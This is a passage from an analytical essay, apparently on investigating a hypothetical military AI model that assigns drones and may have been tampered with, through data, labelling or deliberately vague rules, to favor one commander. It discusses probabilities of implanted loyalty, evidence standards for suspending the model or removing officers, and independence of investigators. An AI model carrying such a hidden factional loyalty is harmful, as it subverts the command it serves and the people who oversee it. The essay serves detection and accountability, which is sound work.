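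An accidental loyalty also offers an innocent explanation only for the model's behavior, not for a false label on a file or an upload that nobody requested. If investigators found a record ten times as probable under tampering as under an accident, the probability of tampering in the celebrated general's case would rise from 9 percent to 50 percent.

Investigators can estimate how often this kind of bias arises by accident by giving the same disputes to models from other suppliers. If those models also favor A, and nobody connected with A had access to them, the cause is probably something in public text. If only the contractor's model favors A, the cause is probably specific to the contractor's data or development process, but it may still be innocent, as it would be if the lopsided exercise records were responsible.

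### When someone leaves the rule vague on purpose

Deliberate vagueness is the hardest form of tampering to prove. Suppose, in a variant of the hypothetical case, that the model favors whoever leads the task force and that a clear rule removes the preference. Every test would then point to ambiguous specification. But the person who wrote "follow the responsible commander" might have left it vague on purpose, knowing that most of the labellers came from A's headquarters and would interpret it in A's favor.

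If a drafter made the rule vague on purpose, no file would be false, the labellers would be honest, and nobody would have exceeded their authority. A rule that was vague by accident would have produced the same model. The calculation above can't distinguish the two cases because it treats both as the same explanation. Only evidence about what the drafter knew and wanted could distinguish them.

There are also good reasons to leave a rule vague. Who controls a unit depends on the latest order, so a drafter may not want to specify that in the rule. A's and B's staffs may have agreed on wording that each could interpret in its own favor because they couldn't agree on anything clearer. Or the drafter may have wanted a rule short enough for people to remember.

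We can test these explanations against the drafting history. Suppose an early draft stated that the garrison commander controls drones based at the garrison, and the drafter deleted that sentence as too detailed. The deletion is weak evidence of intent, since drafters often shorten texts. If B's lawyer then asked the drafter to restore the sentence and the drafter refused, the drafter knew that the rule was unclear. If the contractor later reported that A had won 43 of 50 trial disputes and the drafter still refused to clarify the rule, the drafter also knew that the rule favored A.

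Knowing the effect is still different from wanting it, as the account of Juniper's engineers illustrates. The drafter may have expected a senior officer to settle the matter. Investigators should therefore compare the rejected corrections with those the drafter accepted. Suppose the drafter rejected four of 22 proposed corrections, including the only two that would have helped B. Four chosen at random would include both of those only about 2.6 percent of the time. But corrections about authority are probably more contentious than corrections about wording, so investigators should compare these two mainly with other corrections about authority.

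The drafter's stated reasons also matter. A drafter who objected to detail is less believable if they accepted longer additions elsewhere, and one who wanted flexibility is less believable if they filled every gap that might have helped B. The clearest evidence would be a message such as "leave it, our people are doing the labels". Not finding such a message proves little, because the people involved could have talked in person.

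If investigators can show only that the drafter knew about the tilt and did nothing, they have evidence of neglect. That may be enough to take the drafter off the project, but it doesn't prove a plan to help A.

### How much proof each decision needs

The command doesn't need all four findings before it acts. Rid and Buchanan observe that governments decide for themselves when an attribution is good enough for action, and the right level depends on what the action is. A simple rule is to act when the probability that action is justified exceeds

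*W* / (*W* + *M*)

where *W* is the harm of acting when it isn't justified and *M* is the harm of failing to act when it is. If leaving a factional model in service would be 20 times as harmful as suspending a sound one, the command should suspend it at any probability above about 5 percent. If convicting an innocent officer is 20 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is about 95 percent. Courts don't set a number, but the calculation shows why one standard can't serve for both decisions.

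| Decision | What investigators have to show | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model | It may favor a commander against the rules | Reasonable suspicion |
| Retrain it | Which data, scores or rules probably caused the preference | More likely than not, with tests of the new model |
| Remove an officer | That officer's misconduct, or neglect serious enough to make the officer unfit for the post | At least more likely than not |
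| Prosecute | Who did it, with the state of mind that the offense requires | Enough evidence to charge, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict |

The hypothetical command could suspend the model after the name exchange, before anyone knew the cause. It should preserve the weights, the data and the documents in use before retraining anything, because a repair could destroy evidence needed for later decisions.

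The 87 percent is the chance that someone implanted the behavior, not the chance that A is guilty. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the engineer did it, if anyone did, and a 30 percent chance that A ordered it if the engineer did. The chance that A ordered the engineer to do it is then 0.87 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 21 percent. This would justify searching their messages but fall far short of the standard for removing A for misconduct.

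Some measures protect the command without a finding against anyone. A senior officer can take the drone assignments away from the model, suspend the engineer's access and give A no part in choosing a replacement. In the US armed forces, superiors can also relieve an officer of command for loss of confidence, without proof of an offense. This lets them act quickly against a real threat, but it also makes it easy for a rival to get an officer removed by framing them. A board must find misconduct more likely than not before discharging an officer for it, and a court-martial needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

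An intelligence assessment can't replace such a hearing. ODNI's directive excludes purely law enforcement information, and its term "very likely" describes an analyst's judgment. An accused officer should be able to examine the records, challenge the probabilities and have an expert repeat the tests.

### When the suspect commands the investigators

A may outrank everyone who would normally investigate. Even without giving an improper order, A could choose the team, limit its questions, decide which records it sees and write its members' performance reports. US military law forbids attempts to influence a court-martial improperly, but this offers less protection to engineers who test a model months before anyone is charged.

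In the hypothetical case, an officer senior to both A and B should appoint the investigators. B's staff should not run the inquiry, because B gains if A loses command and someone on B's staff might have planted the evidence. The contractor also has a conflict of interest, since it may prefer to blame one dishonest engineer than admit that its labelling was poor, or to call tampering an accident to keep its contract.

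An inspector general is the obvious choice to investigate, but some are more independent than others. One on A's own staff answers to A. The Pentagon's inspector general is outside A's chain of command, but the secretary of defense can block some of that office's investigations on national security grounds, and the president can remove the inspector general. If the model favors the secretary or the president, the inquiry would have to come from Congress or a court with the power to demand records.

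Congress doesn't always get internal agency records. NSA officials told Senator Wyden's staff in 2018 that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report about Dual EC, but the NSA later claimed it couldn't find it, according to CyberScoop.

People inside the command also need a safe way to report pressure. ODNI has an ombuds who hears complaints from intelligence analysts about bias and political interference. The ombuds holds no other post in the office and keeps complaints confidential, with exceptions such as serious misconduct. Analysts from other agencies normally have to use their own agency's procedures first, but they can go directly to the ombuds if they believe those procedures won't keep their names secret. A similar office could protect a technician on A's staff, as long as A had no say over its work. The ODNI ombuds can recommend changes and start inquiries, but the directive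 doesn't grant the power to overrule a commander.

Investigators can reduce their own bias by how they organize the work. Rid and Buchanan suggest that, when the stakes are high, a second team should repeat the whole process. The hypothetical command could give both teams the files with A and B replaced by neutral labels, so that neither team knows whom its findings would hurt. It could also have them write down their probabilities before they see the test results. If both teams then blamed the engineer, their agreement would count for less than two independent findings, because any forged record in their shared archive would have misled them both.
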